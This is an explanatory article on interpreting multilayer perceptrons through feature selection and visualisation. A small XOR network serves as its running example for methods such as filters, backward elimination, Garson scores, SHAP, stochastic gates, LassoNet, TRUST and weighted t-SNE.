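# Feature selection and visualisation for understanding multilayer perceptrons

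## What a multilayer perceptron computes, and what it means to understand one

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that turns a list of numbers into an output by passing the list through successive layers of weighted sums. A typical use is to estimate one quantity, such as the price of an apartment, from measured ones, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Each measured quantity is called an input feature, or input. The calculation consists of multiplications, additions and one simple nonlinear function, but a person who has every number in front of them usually still cannot say what the network does. Two common remedies are feature selection, which keeps some of the original inputs and discards the rest, and visualisation, which here means drawing the inputs and the outputs. How much either can help depends on what the network computes and what the person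 wants to know about it.

### From inputs to output

The simplest MLP has a row of inputs, one hidden layer of units and an output. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write the work of the hidden layer as

h = g(Wx + b)

where x is the list of inputs, W is a table of weights with one row for each hidden unit and one column for each input, b is a list of constants (the biases), and g is a nonlinear function, the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. For a single hidden unit j and n inputs, that comes to

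hj = g(wj1·x1 + wj2·x2 + … + wjn·xn + bj)

If the network has one numerical output and m hidden units, the output is a further weighted sum:

y = u1·h1 + u2·h2 + … + um·hm + c

Deeper networks repeat the hidden step, with each layer taking the previous layer's results as its inputs.

Most of what follows uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), as the activation function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Jurafsky and Martin show that without it two layers collapse into one, because W2(W1x + b1) + b2 equals (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2), which has the form of a single layer. The collapsed network would be easy to interpret, because each input would have one number, the amount the output changes when that input rises by one. With ReLU, a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on an interval if it is wide enough, as the textbook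 chapter *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* points out. So a person can infer almost nothing about the shape of the function a model computes from the fact that it is an MLP.

### Network A

A very small network will serve as the running example. Network A has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3. Each is either 0 or 1, and all eight combinations are equally likely. It has two hidden units and one output:

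h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ, and x3 never makes a difference. This function of x1 and x2 is called "exclusive or", or XOR. Without x3, network A is a standard textbook example. Kang's *L2 deep feedforward networks* works through the same weights for all four input pairs, and Jurafsky and Martin give a version with an extra ReLU on the output, which doesn't change the result for inputs of 0 and 1.

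XOR is a textbook example because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute it. Such a unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, it must output 0 for (0, 0), which requires b ≤ 0, and 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which requires w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w1 + w2 + b must also be above zero, so the unit outputs 1 for (1, 1), where XOR is 0. The hidden layer avoids this problem by mapping both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, after which one weighted sum is enough.

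### What training changes

Network A has hand-chosen weights, but in practice an algorithm finds the weights, starting from small random numbers. The algorithm compares the network's output with the correct answer for each example in a dataset, works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure is called gradient descent, and backpropagation is the method for computing all those rates of change at once. Training changes only the weights and biases. The person who builds the network chooses the number of layers, the number of hidden units and the activation function beforehand.

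One training step on network A illustrates this. Suppose the output weight on h2 is −1.5 instead of −2, and training reduces half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the network gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, but the right answer is 0. The step moves the weight on h2 from −1.5 to −1.55, closer to −2. It also moves the weight on h1 from 1 to 0.9, although 1 was already right, and the weight from x3 into h1 from 0 to −0.05, although x3 is irrelevant. Later steps on other examples counteract these side effects but seldom restore an exact zero, so the weight table of a trained network rarely shows plainly that an input is idle.

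### Why a person cannot read the function off the weights

Even without that clutter, the table is easy to misread. In network A, raising x1 lowers the output when x2 is 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 when x2 is 0. A natural way to read the table is to multiply the weights along each path from an input to the output and add the products, which misses this dependence on x2. For x1 the sum is 1·1 + 1·(−2) = −1, and x2 gives the same result, which suggests that raising either input always lowers the output. That would be true if the two ReLUs were removed from network A, because y would then be 2 − x1 − x2, with a slope of −1 for each input.

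Many different weight tables also give the same function. Multiplying every weight into h1 by ten and dividing the output weight on h1 by ten leaves the output unchanged for every input. Jurafsky and Martin note that the weights in their AND and OR examples are one choice out of infinitely many. An input can even have large weights without affecting the output. For example, network A could have two more hidden units, both equal to ReLU(x3), with output weights of 5 and −5. The table would then have conspicuous entries for x3, but their effects on the output would cancel exactly.

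MLPs are also hard to understand because of their size. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones, which is about as easy as image recognition gets, and the layer sizes they report imply roughly 117,000 weights. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe a diagram that shows each connection as a line, with colour for the sign of the weight and thickness for its magnitude, but they acknowledge that most networks have too many connections for it to be easy to interpret.

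### Four questions

"What does this network do?" can mean at least four things:

- Which inputs matter to the output?
- How does the output move when they change?
- How do the hidden units produce the output?
- Do the inputs cause the outcome in the world?

The table for network A shows which inputs matter (x1 and x2 do, x3 does not) and how the output responds to them. One number per input cannot describe that response, because raising x1 adds 1 to the output when x2 is 0 and subtracts 1 when x2 is 1. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Most established methods address the same two questions of which inputs matter and how the output responds. Pizarroso and colleagues list ten methods for getting information out of an MLP. Nine either score the inputs or trace the output's response to them, and the tenth is the diagram of weights.

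Explaining how the hidden units produce the output is a separate and harder problem. In network A, a person might describe h1 as counting how many of x1 and x2 are on, or as an OR gate that responds when at least one is on. Both descriptions fit every row. Méloux and colleagues studied this ambiguity by training a small MLP with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then running every possible sub-network on its own. They found 85 sub-networks that always gave the right answer, each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to label its units as logic gates. As they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled sub-networks rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks where they found none. No network had exactly one labelled sub-network.

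Those counts are probably too high. A sub-network that gives the right answers in isolation need not be the part that produces them in the intact network, and Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also account for the excluded parts. Training one network on several logic gates at once also lowered the counts. Still, anyone can state in one line which inputs matter to the XOR network and how its output responds, and that description does not determine the internal mechanism.

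The question about causes differs from the others because examining the network cannot answer it. Suppose network A predicts whether a staircase lamp is on, and x1 and x2 are the positions of the switches at the bottom and the top. Flipping a switch changes the lamp. Now suppose that x1 and x2 come instead from two indicator lights that show the switch positions. The weights and the table are identical, but painting over an indicator does not affect the lamp, because the house is wired so that the switches control the lamp and the indicators do not.

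### Selecting inputs, ranking inputs, and two lookalikes

People reduce or rank a network's inputs for two purposes. The first is to get a simpler network. They select inputs before training, using a statistic of the data or trying different subsets, or during training, using a penalty on the weights. The second is to describe an existing network by giving each input an importance score, which is meant to express how much the network relies on that input. SHAP and LIME, which *Optimisation-Based Feature Selection for Regression Neural Networks Towards Explainability* (Liapis, Tsoka and Papageorgiou, 2025) cites as widely used examples, score inputs this way without changing the network.

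In network A the two purposes agree, because dropping x3 is equivalent to scoring it at zero. They can lead to different results when inputs are redundant, meaning that they carry the same information about the output. For example, if we add a fourth input x4 that always equals x1, the trained network may use both, and an accurate description of it would then list both. A selection procedure may drop x1, keep x4, and lose no accuracy, but this does not mean that x1 was unimportant in the larger network.

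The method that Liapis and colleagues propose is a borderline case. It starts from a trained network, resets the first layer's weights so that only a fixed number of inputs stay connected, and includes further training. They then treat how often each input stays connected as a sign of its contribution to the model's predictions. This frequency seems a reasonable guide to which inputs suffice for networks of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about the original network, because the procedure changes that network's weights.

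Making a network smaller does not necessarily make it easier to understand. An MLP with 20 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output has 1,101 weights and biases. Cutting the inputs to five reduces that to 351, which gives a person fewer quantities to think about, but the hidden layer is as hard to interpret as before.

Feature extraction also reduces the number of inputs, but by combining the originals into new quantities. Liapis and colleagues prefer selection where experts have to interpret the result, because the remaining inputs keep their original meaning. Some extracted features are also easy to interpret. Network A would work just as well with the single input s = x1 + x2, which is the number of the two inputs that are on. A weighted combination of 20 medical measurements is harder to interpret.

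The term "feature visualisation" needs similar care, because much of the literature doesn't use it to mean plotting input features. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026), for instance, uses it to mean showing the patterns that activate a network's neurons, and treats it separately from plots of the layers' outputs. Feature visualisation in this sense, applied to h2 in network A, would find the input x1 = x2 = 1, which is a clue to the mechanism. A plot of y against x1 and x2 shows only how the output responds, and would look the same for any other network that computes XOR.

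### Understanding as something a person can do

Deciding whether somebody has understood a network requires a definition of interpretability. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) observes that researchers have not agreed on one and often conflate several. It proposes measuring interpretability through what people do with a model, rather than directly in the model. A designer can control features such as the number of inputs and whether the model's internals are displayed. A researcher can then measure how well people predict the model's output for a given input (its simulatability), whether they follow the model when doing so would help them, and whether they notice when it makes a large mistake. On this view, the better people do these things, the more interpretable the model is. The experiments used linear regressions,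 but the same definition applies to MLPs.

This is arguably too broad for a network as small as A, since a person holding the eight-row table can predict its output perfectly and know nothing about its hidden units. That is a good reason to keep the question about mechanism separate. With 20 binary inputs, though, the table has 1,048,576 rows, and nobody predicts from that without some shorter description of what the network does.

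The abilities also require different knowledge. Someone who has learned that y is 1 when x1 and x2 differ can simulate network A without mistakes. But if an electrician has since added a third switch to the staircase, and x3 records its position, the network will be wrong about the lamp half the time. The person can't detect this error from the rule alone and has to know something about the house.

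## How the inputs of a network are ranked and selected

The most direct way to select inputs is to train a network on every subset and compare the errors. This is practical for network A, whose three inputs have only eight subsets. The table gives the lowest mean squared error that any network can reach with each subset.

| Inputs kept | Lowest mean squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| any single input | 0.25 |
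| x1 and x3, or x2 and x3 | 0.25 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| all three | 0 |

The figure of 0.25 recurs because, unless both x1 and x2 are included, the best prediction is always 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in every row.

Twenty inputs have 1,048,576 subsets, so comparing them all would require training over a million networks. *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (Wojtas and Chen, 2020) points out that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Practical methods therefore avoid testing every subset. Filters score the inputs from the data alone, before any training. Wrappers train networks on a limited number of subsets, and embedded methods make the selection part of training.

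### Filters

A filter scores each input by how closely it relates to the output in the data, and keeps the inputs with the highest scores. The best-known score is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two quantities follow a straight line:

r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) · sd(y))

Here sd is the standard deviation, and the covariance cov(x, y) is the average of x·y minus the product of the two averages. Mutual information also picks up curved relationships. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) gives the usual definition:

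I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output, which measures its uncertainty, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. An output that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. An input that completely determines this output shares 1 bit of mutual information with it, while an unrelated input shares 0 bits.

Filters take little computation, since they need one calculation per input and no network. In network A, however, they fail to identify the relevant inputs. Both x1 and y are 1 in two of the eight rows, so the average of x1·y is 1/4. The averages of x1 and y are 1/2 each, and their product is also 1/4, so the covariance is zero. Mutual information is zero too, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of x1. The same is true of x2 and x3. A filter with any cutoff above zero therefore drops both relevant inputs along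 with the irrelevant one. In a finite sample the scores would differ slightly from zero, and chance would decide the ranking.

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, call it a major limitation of filters that evaluating inputs one at a time generally misses those that act mainly through interactions. Scoring pairs would solve the problem in network A, where x1 and x2 together share 1 bit of information with y. But 20 inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and larger groups need more data for a reliable estimate. Some filters compare inputs with each other to help avoid selecting near-copies. For example, the "maximum relevance, minimum redundancy" filter subtracts from each input's score its average mutual information with the inputs already in the subset. In network A, these subtracted terms are all zero as well.

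Network A is an extreme case. In most real relationships, at least some individual inputs probably correlate with the output. When Liapis and colleagues compared five ways of choosing inputs on eight regression datasets, ranking by Pearson correlation came second for networks with one or two hidden layers.

### Wrappers

A wrapper trains networks on different subsets of the inputs and scores each subset by its error on validation data, which is held back from training. Forward selection starts with no inputs, tries each one in turn, keeps the one that lowers the error most, and repeats. In network A it stops at the first step, because no single input improves on 0.25. Forcing it to add an input anyway helps only if it happens to pick x1 or x2, because the next step then adds the other. If it picks x3, neither x1 nor x2 lowers the error in the next step, and the error reaches zero only with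 all three inputs.

Backward elimination works in the opposite direction. It starts with all the inputs and removes the one whose absence does the least harm. In network A, removing x1 or x2 raises the error to 0.25 and removing x3 leaves it at zero, so x3 goes. Any further removal would raise the error, so the procedure stops with x1 and x2. Starting from the full set means that inputs which work only in combination are still together when the procedure tests them. Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, found that most selection methods for MLPs use this procedure, and they set it out as a loop:

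1. Train a network on all the remaining inputs.
2. Remove one input temporarily, and either retrain the network without it or leave the other weights as they are.
3. Measure the validation error, put the input back, and do the same for each of the others.
4. Permanently remove the input whose absence gave the lowest error, and start again.

The choice in step 2 greatly affects the number of trainings needed. Going from 20 inputs down to one takes 19 trainings without the extra retraining and 209 with it. Forward selection of five inputs out of 20 takes 90. Romero and Sopena also trained 100 networks for every training step, with different splits of the data, and averaged the errors. At that rate, a full elimination from 20 inputs with the extra retraining would take 20,900 networks. They surveyed more than 60 papers and found only seven methods that retrained before scoring an input, one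 of which was pure backward elimination.

Romero and Sopena argue for retraining the network after removing an input, because its other weights were trained with that input present. Without retraining, the error after removal measures how much those weights depend on the input, but the person selecting inputs wants to know how well a network could do without it. Suppose network A has a fourth input x4 that copies x1, and training has split the weight evenly between them. Setting x1 to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.125, although a network trained without x1 would make no errors. Romero and Sopena got better results with retraining on the harder of their two synthetic problems and on their benchmark data. Without retraining, removing any input from the network in that synthetic problem caused large errors, and the choice of what to remove was close to random.

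Network A is simple enough that retraining does not change which input is removed first. If x1 is set to zero without retraining, the output becomes x2, which is wrong in half the rows, so the error is 0.5. Some methods use the input's average value instead of zero. With x1 held at 0.5, the output is 0.5 in every row and the error is 0.25, the same as after retraining. Removing x3 gives an error of zero with either method, so x3 is removed first.

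Romero and Sopena also compared two rules for when to stop training. The first stops when the validation error is lowest, the usual precaution against overfitting (learning chance patterns in the training data). The second continues until the training error reaches a minimum. Neither was clearly better. Their explanation is that overtraining forces the network to use every input as much as possible, so the differences between inputs become larger when the procedure removes each one.

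Wojtas and Chen avoid retraining a network for each subset of inputs by using two networks. The first learns the task from many subsets, with the other inputs set to zero. The second takes a list of which inputs are switched on and learns to predict the first network's error. Its gradients guide the search towards better subsets and supply the final ranking. The user has to fix the size of the subset in advance, and the method still examines only a small fraction of the possible subsets.

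### Scores read off the weights

The simplest way to rank the inputs of a trained network without further training is to add up the absolute values of the weights leaving each input. Liapis and colleagues use this score as one of their comparison rankings. *DANNP* describes a pruning tool that combines the score with input selection. The tool deletes the weights that contribute least to accuracy until the training error has risen by 1% or a set number of rounds has passed. It then drops any input that has lost all its connections and ranks the rest by their sums of absolute weights.

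Garson's algorithm, from 1991, also includes the output weights. For input i, in the notation used earlier (w for the weights into the hidden units, u for the output weights), the usual form of the score is

Gi = Σj [ |uj| / Σl |ul| ] · [ |wji| / Σk |wjk| ]

The first bracket is hidden unit j's share of all the weight entering the output, and the second is input i's share of all the weight entering unit j. The inputs' scores add up to 100%. In network A, x1 and x2 each account for half of the weight entering each hidden unit and x3 for none, so the scores are 50%, 50% and 0%.

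The connection weights score, which Olden and two colleagues proposed in 2004, keeps the signs:

Oi = Σj wji · uj

This is the sum over paths from earlier, which gave a misleading −1 for both x1 and x2 in network A. It gives 0 for x3, so both formulas identify the right two inputs. Beck, describing the *NeuralNetTools* software package for analysing networks, notes that Garson's score has no direction and that the package computes it only for networks with one hidden layer. Connection weights also work with several hidden layers, but their size has no fixed scale, so Beck advises against comparing them between models.

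Neither formula contains the biases or the activation function, so both can overstate an input's importance. An example in Beck's documentation has two inputs and two hidden units. The weights into the first hidden unit are 1.49 and 0.16, those into the second are −0.19 and −0.16, and the output weights are −0.52 and 0.81. The formula above gives Garson scores of 68% and 32%, and the connection weights are −0.93 and −0.21, so both measures rank the first input well above the second. However, the first hidden unit has a bias of 13.12. If the activation function is logistic, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1, that bias keeps the unit's output almost exactly at 1 unless the first input falls below about −4. For inputs of ordinary size, only the second hidden unit varies, and its weights for the two inputs are nearly equal.

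### Scores from the network's output

Other scores treat the network as a function and measure only how its output or error responds. These scores need no retraining.

**Permutation importance** measures how much the error rises when one input's values are shuffled among the data points. Shuffling breaks the link between that input and everything else but keeps its range and average. In network A, the shuffled value of x1 differs from the original about half the time, and the output flips whenever it does. The expected rise in mean squared error is therefore 0.5 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 0 for x3. The method takes one pass through the data per input, or a few if the analyst averages several shuffles.

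**Gradient sensitivity** uses the slope of the output with respect to each input, which backpropagation computes for every data point. To rank the inputs, the analyst must combine these slopes across the data points. Romero and Sopena list the average square, the average absolute value and the maximum among the options. Averaging the signed slopes is risky because positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, if the inputs of network A can take any value between 0 and 1, the slope for x1 is +1 when x1 + x2 is below 1 and −1 when it is above 1. These slopes average to zero over the full range of inputs, but the average absolute slope is 1 for x1 and x2, and 0 for x3.

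**LIME** explains one prediction at a time. It varies the inputs around a chosen data point, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model that gives nearby points more weight. Each input's score is its slope in the linear model, and an analyst can rank the inputs by averaging the absolute values of their scores over many data points. Wei (2025), in *SAFE-IML*, identifies the weighting as a major weakness because its settings determine how accurate the explanation is. In Network A, for example, around the row where x1 and x2 are both 1, the slopes for the two inputs are zero if all rows count equally and approach −1 as the weight concentrates on the nearest rows.

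**SHAP** divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. It adds the inputs one by one, measures how much each changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For example, the average output of network A is 0.5. In the row where x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and y = 1, adding the first of the two relevant inputs leaves the expected output at 0.5, and adding the second raises it to 1. Each relevant input is added after the other in half the orders, so each scores 0.25, and x3 scores 0. In rows where y = 0, x1 and x2 each score −0.25, which is why rankings use average absolute values. An exact calculation must cover every subset of the inputs, so software usually approximates it, but Wei still counts heavy computation among SHAP's main drawbacks.

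### Stochastic gates

The standard embedded method for linear models is the Lasso, which adds a penalty λ·Σ|θi| to the error, where θi is the coefficient of input i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to exactly zero. The same penalty can be applied to the first layer of an MLP, but *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* reports that ordinary gradient descent then leaves many small nonzero weights, so the user must choose a threshold afterwards.

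The paper's solution is a gate on each input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the input before it enters the network. Ideally each gate would be fully open or fully shut, and the penalty would count the open ones. Gradient descent cannot work with a count, which changes only in jumps, so the method adds noise to make the gates adjustable by small steps. Each input d has a trainable number μd, which starts at 0.5. One round of training goes as follows:

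1. For each input, draw a random number εd from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a fixed standard deviation σ.
2. Set the gate to zd = max(0, min(1, μd + εd)).
3. Multiply each input by its gate, run the network and compute the error.
4. Add the penalty λ·Σd Φ(μd/σ), where Φ(μd/σ) is the probability that the gate is at least partly open.
5. Use gradient descent to adjust the network's weights and the numbers μd together.

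If σ is 0.5, for example, a gate starts with an 84% chance of being open. Once μd has fallen to −0.5, the chance is 16%, so the gate still opens occasionally and the input can return if it proves useful. After training, the user switches off the noise and computes each gate's value as max(0, min(1, μd)). On the paper's synthetic data, the gates ended at 0 or 1. Where the signal is weak, training until the gates reach these values can cause overfitting, so the paper recommends stopping early and keeping the inputs whose gates exceed a cutoff such as 0.5.

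For network A, the ideal version of the objective can be calculated from the table of subsets. Keeping x1 and x2 adds no error and a penalty of 2λ. Keeping no inputs gives an error of 0.25 and no penalty. Keeping any single input gives a total of 0.25 + λ, so it is never the best choice. The optimum keeps both relevant inputs if λ is below 0.125 and drops all inputs if λ is above it. The objective therefore has no bias against inputs that work only as a pair, although gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

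The choice of noise also affects how consistently inputs are selected. Earlier gates used a distribution with heavier tails, and the paper reports that the selected inputs then varied considerably from run to run. This is a serious problem when the aim is to identify the relevant inputs, but it does little harm when the aim is to shrink a network, since any small set of weights will do.

### LassoNet

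LassoNet reaches exact zeros by a different route. It adds a direct connection from each input to the output, called a skip connection, so the prediction is the sum of a linear model and an ordinary MLP. If θj is the skip weight of input j, training minimises

error + λ · Σj |θj|

subject to |wkj| ≤ M · |θj| for every first-layer hidden unit k

The constraint ties the hidden weights of each input j to its skip weight θj, so when θj reaches zero, those hidden weights must also be zero and the network no longer uses that input. M controls how much the hidden layers can contribute. With M = 0, only the linear model remains and LassoNet becomes the Lasso. With a very large M, the constraint has practically no effect.

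Training begins with the full network and no penalty. The algorithm then raises λ by a small percentage and runs several passes through the data. Each pass makes an ordinary gradient step, then corrects the skip weights and first-layer weights to restore the constraint, which sets some inputs to exactly zero. An input with a small skip weight can stay if its first-layer weights are large, because the correction takes both into account. The cycle repeats until no inputs are left. Lemhadri and colleagues found that going from the full network to sparse ones gave better predictions than starting sparse and adding inputs. They estimated that the whole sequence takes about as much computation as training a single model, because each stage starts from the previous solution.

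A network can satisfy the constraint and still compute XOR, where neither input has a linear effect of its own, because the hidden layer can compensate for the skip connections. With M = 10, skip weights of 0.1 on x1 and x2 are enough to allow network A's hidden weights of 1. These skip connections add 0.1·(x1 + x2) to the output, and reducing the output weight on h1 from 1 to 0.9 cancels this exactly. With M = 0 there is no hidden layer, so the best the network can do is the best linear model, which is a constant, and all three inputs drop out.

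Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial LassoNet* that selection with this kind of penalty is unstable when data are noisy, especially with few samples and many inputs. One of their datasets has 87 samples with 1,264 spectral measurements each. Their method keeps LassoNet's constraint but changes the error. For every data point, the algorithm finds the small change to the inputs that would raise the error most, then trains on a weighted mixture of the original and altered points. They do this because they assume that some inputs that predict the output only by coincidence are more sensitive to such changes, though this need not hold for all such inputs.

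### The feature selection layer

The feature selection layer is a simpler method that puts one trainable weight on each input before the first hidden layer. The final weights serve as importance scores. In the original 2021 version, the weights start at 1/n for n inputs and are trained together with the rest of the network, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to 1. The method requires training a new network, so it cannot be used to explain an existing one.

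Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, adapted the layer for trained networks. They put it in front of the network, freeze the network's weights, and set the layer's weights to 1 so that the output is unchanged at first. They then run the data through the combined model several times, using backpropagation to update only the layer's weights. A Lasso-type penalty pulls these weights down, and a ReLU prevents negative values. Afterwards the user can remove the layer to recover the original network.

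In front of network A, the weight on x3 has no effect on the error, so the penalty reduces it to zero. The weights on x1 and x2 settle where reducing them further would raise the error more than it would lower the penalty. With mean squared error and λ = 0.03, both settle at 0.98.

Suwa and colleagues note that the layer can improve predictions by amplifying useful inputs and damping noise. When it does, the combined model computes something different from the original network, and the scores describe the combined model. A low weight may then mean that the original network relied on an input that made its predictions worse.

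### TRUST

TRUST, a method from Liapis and colleagues, disconnects inputs from a trained network by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each input m has an unknown Zm that is either 0 or 1. If Zm is 0, the constraints force all the first-layer weights from that input to zero. Another constraint sets the sum of the Zm to the number of inputs the user wants to keep. The program minimises the absolute error and leaves the later layers unchanged.

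Each ReLU also needs a yes-or-no unknown for every data point, because it is either on or off, so the program grows quickly with the dataset. TRUST therefore replaces the data with a smaller number of representative points. In one dataset of aerofoil measurements, about 104 points stand in for 1,203. With ten hidden units per layer, that still makes roughly 1,040 yes-or-no unknowns per hidden layer. In their experiments Liapis and colleagues removed one input per round:

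1. Train the network on the remaining inputs and find the representative points.
2. Solve the program with the first-layer weights fixed at their trained values, to find the best input to drop.
3. Solve it again from that starting point, now allowing first-layer weights and biases of up to twice their trained size in either direction, with a limit of 60 seconds.
4. Use the new weights as the starting point for training without the rejected input, and repeat until one input is left.

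Step 3 is a compromise between the two forms of backward elimination. The first layer can adapt to the loss of an input before the method chooses, without a full retraining for each candidate. Because of the time limit, the solver may stop before proving its answer optimal. Liapis and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to many inputs is left for future work.

For network A, the first round removes x3 without increasing the error. In the second round, the best possible average error is 0.5 whether x1 or x2 is removed, so the choice is arbitrary. An input's importance score is the percentage of rounds it survives, so in a single run one of the two relevant inputs gets 100% and the other 50%, although they play identical roles. Liapis and colleagues average over 15 runs, which would bring both scores closer to 75% if each input were removed equally often in the second round.

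### How many inputs to keep

A ranking does not determine how many inputs to keep, and most of these methods leave that choice to the user, who sets a cutoff for a filter, the number of inputs for TRUST, or the strength of the penalty for stochastic gates. Romero and Sopena describe a way to get a cutoff from the data. The analyst adds an input of random noise, trains the network, and removes every real input whose score falls within the range expected for noise. This guards against keeping useless inputs, but an input can score above noise and still add very little.

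The more common approach is to measure accuracy with each possible number of inputs. In *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa compared sixteen scores this way. They removed inputs in order from least to most important, trained at least ten networks on every subset, and chose the subset with the highest average accuracy. If the difference between two subsets was not statistically significant, they chose the smaller one. They based the choice on test accuracy, which makes the reported accuracy of the chosen subset slightly too high, because the highest of several noisy averages tends to be high partly by chance. Choosing on validation data and then measuring accuracy on separate test data avoids this, and Romero and Sopena split their data this way.

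Accuracy can fall abruptly or gradually as the subset of inputs shrinks. In network A, two inputs give perfect predictions, but one is no better than guessing. The decline is often more gradual on real data. LassoNet reached its best accuracy in classifying mice from protein measurements with about 35 proteins, but Lemhadri and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the measurements captured 70% of the signal. A laboratory that pays for each measurement might reasonably use only that smaller set.

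Someone who wants to understand the network may also accept a greater loss of accuracy than the selection rule allows. In Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa's results for credit approval, the best subset had eight inputs and classified 89.4% of cases correctly, while a single input gave 88%. Their rule selects the eight inputs because the difference is larger than the measurement error, but a single curve can show the whole behaviour of the one-input network.

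## How a network's inputs and outputs are drawn

A network with two inputs can also be drawn on one page, as a surface whose height is the output. With three or more inputs, every drawing leaves something out, and the common plots differ mainly in what they omit. Some show where the data points lie and reduce the output to a colour. Others plot the output against one or two inputs and average over the other inputs or hold them fixed. A few draw the weights and hidden units themselves.

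### Plots of the inputs

The simplest of these is a scatter plot with one input on each axis and a dot for each data point, coloured by the network's output. For network A, a plot of x1 against x2 has dots at the four corners of a square. The two corners where the inputs differ have one colour and the other two have another, so the plot shows the whole function. On a plot of x1 against x3, the output at each corner depends on x2, so every corner has dots of both colours and the plot does not show that x1 matters.

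A plot whose colours show the network's output describes the network, at least at the plotted data points. If the colours instead show the correct answers from the dataset, the plot describes the data and would look the same if nobody had trained a network.

With many inputs there are too many pairs to plot, so people often compress all the inputs into two new axes. In principal component analysis (PCA), the first axis is the weighted sum of the inputs along which the data vary most, and the second is the direction of most variation at right angles to the first. Grisci, Inostroza-Ponta and Dorn (2025), in *Assessing feature scorer results on high-dimensional datasets with t-SNE*, note that PCA gives the same result every time and tends to preserve the large-scale layout of the data, but loses local structure and cannot represent curved relationships faithfully.

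PCA also ignores the output. In network A all three inputs are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1/4, so the data vary equally in every direction and the choice of axes is arbitrary. If somebody recorded x3 as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the first axis would be x3, the one input that doesn't affect the output. Analysts usually rescale the inputs to equal variance to avoid this, but the choice of axes is then arbitrary again.

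t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to keep neighbouring points together. It first converts distances into similarities. If dij is the distance between data points i and j, the similarity of j to i is

p(j|i) = exp(−dij² / 2σi²) / Σk≠i exp(−dik² / 2σi²)

where the width σi is larger in sparse regions of the data. Averaging the similarity of j to i with that of i to j gives one number, pij, for each pair. The algorithm then places the points on a flat page and computes a second set of similarities, qij, in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²). Gradient descent moves the points around to minimise

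Σ pij · log(pij / qij)

Separating two close neighbours raises this sum a lot because their pij is large, while misplacing two points that were never close raises it only slightly. Groups of neighbours therefore usually stay together, but the axes have no meaning, and Grisci and colleagues warn that distances between well-separated groups may have none either. The result can also change with the perplexity, a setting that determines roughly how many neighbours count for each point. Minch (2023), in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, describes such projections as lossy compression and considers a perfect projection possible only in trivial cases.

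Keeping neighbours together does not help with network A. Its eight input combinations are the corners of a cube, and two of each corner's three nearest neighbours have the opposite output, because changing x1 or x2 flips it. A t-SNE plot would therefore tend to mix the colours, although the network separates the two groups without error.

### Weighted t-SNE

Grisci and colleagues deal with irrelevant inputs by bringing in importance scores. Their method, weighted t-SNE, scales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measures the distance between data points a and b as

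d(a, b) = √( Σi (wi · (ai − bi))² )

where wi is the score of input i. This is the same as multiplying every input by its score and then running ordinary t-SNE. With scores of 1, 1 and 0 for network A, the cube collapses into a square. Points that differ only in x3 coincide, which leaves four groups, each with a single output.

Grisci and colleagues got this result in practice with a larger version of the same problem, which had 500 data points and 50 binary inputs, two of which determined the class by XOR. They tried nine ways of scoring the inputs, and three produced the four groups: a random forest, a filter called ReliefF that compares nearby data points, and an MLP with two hidden layers of 20 units. The other six left the classes mixed, so in this case the picture did distinguish good scores from bad ones.

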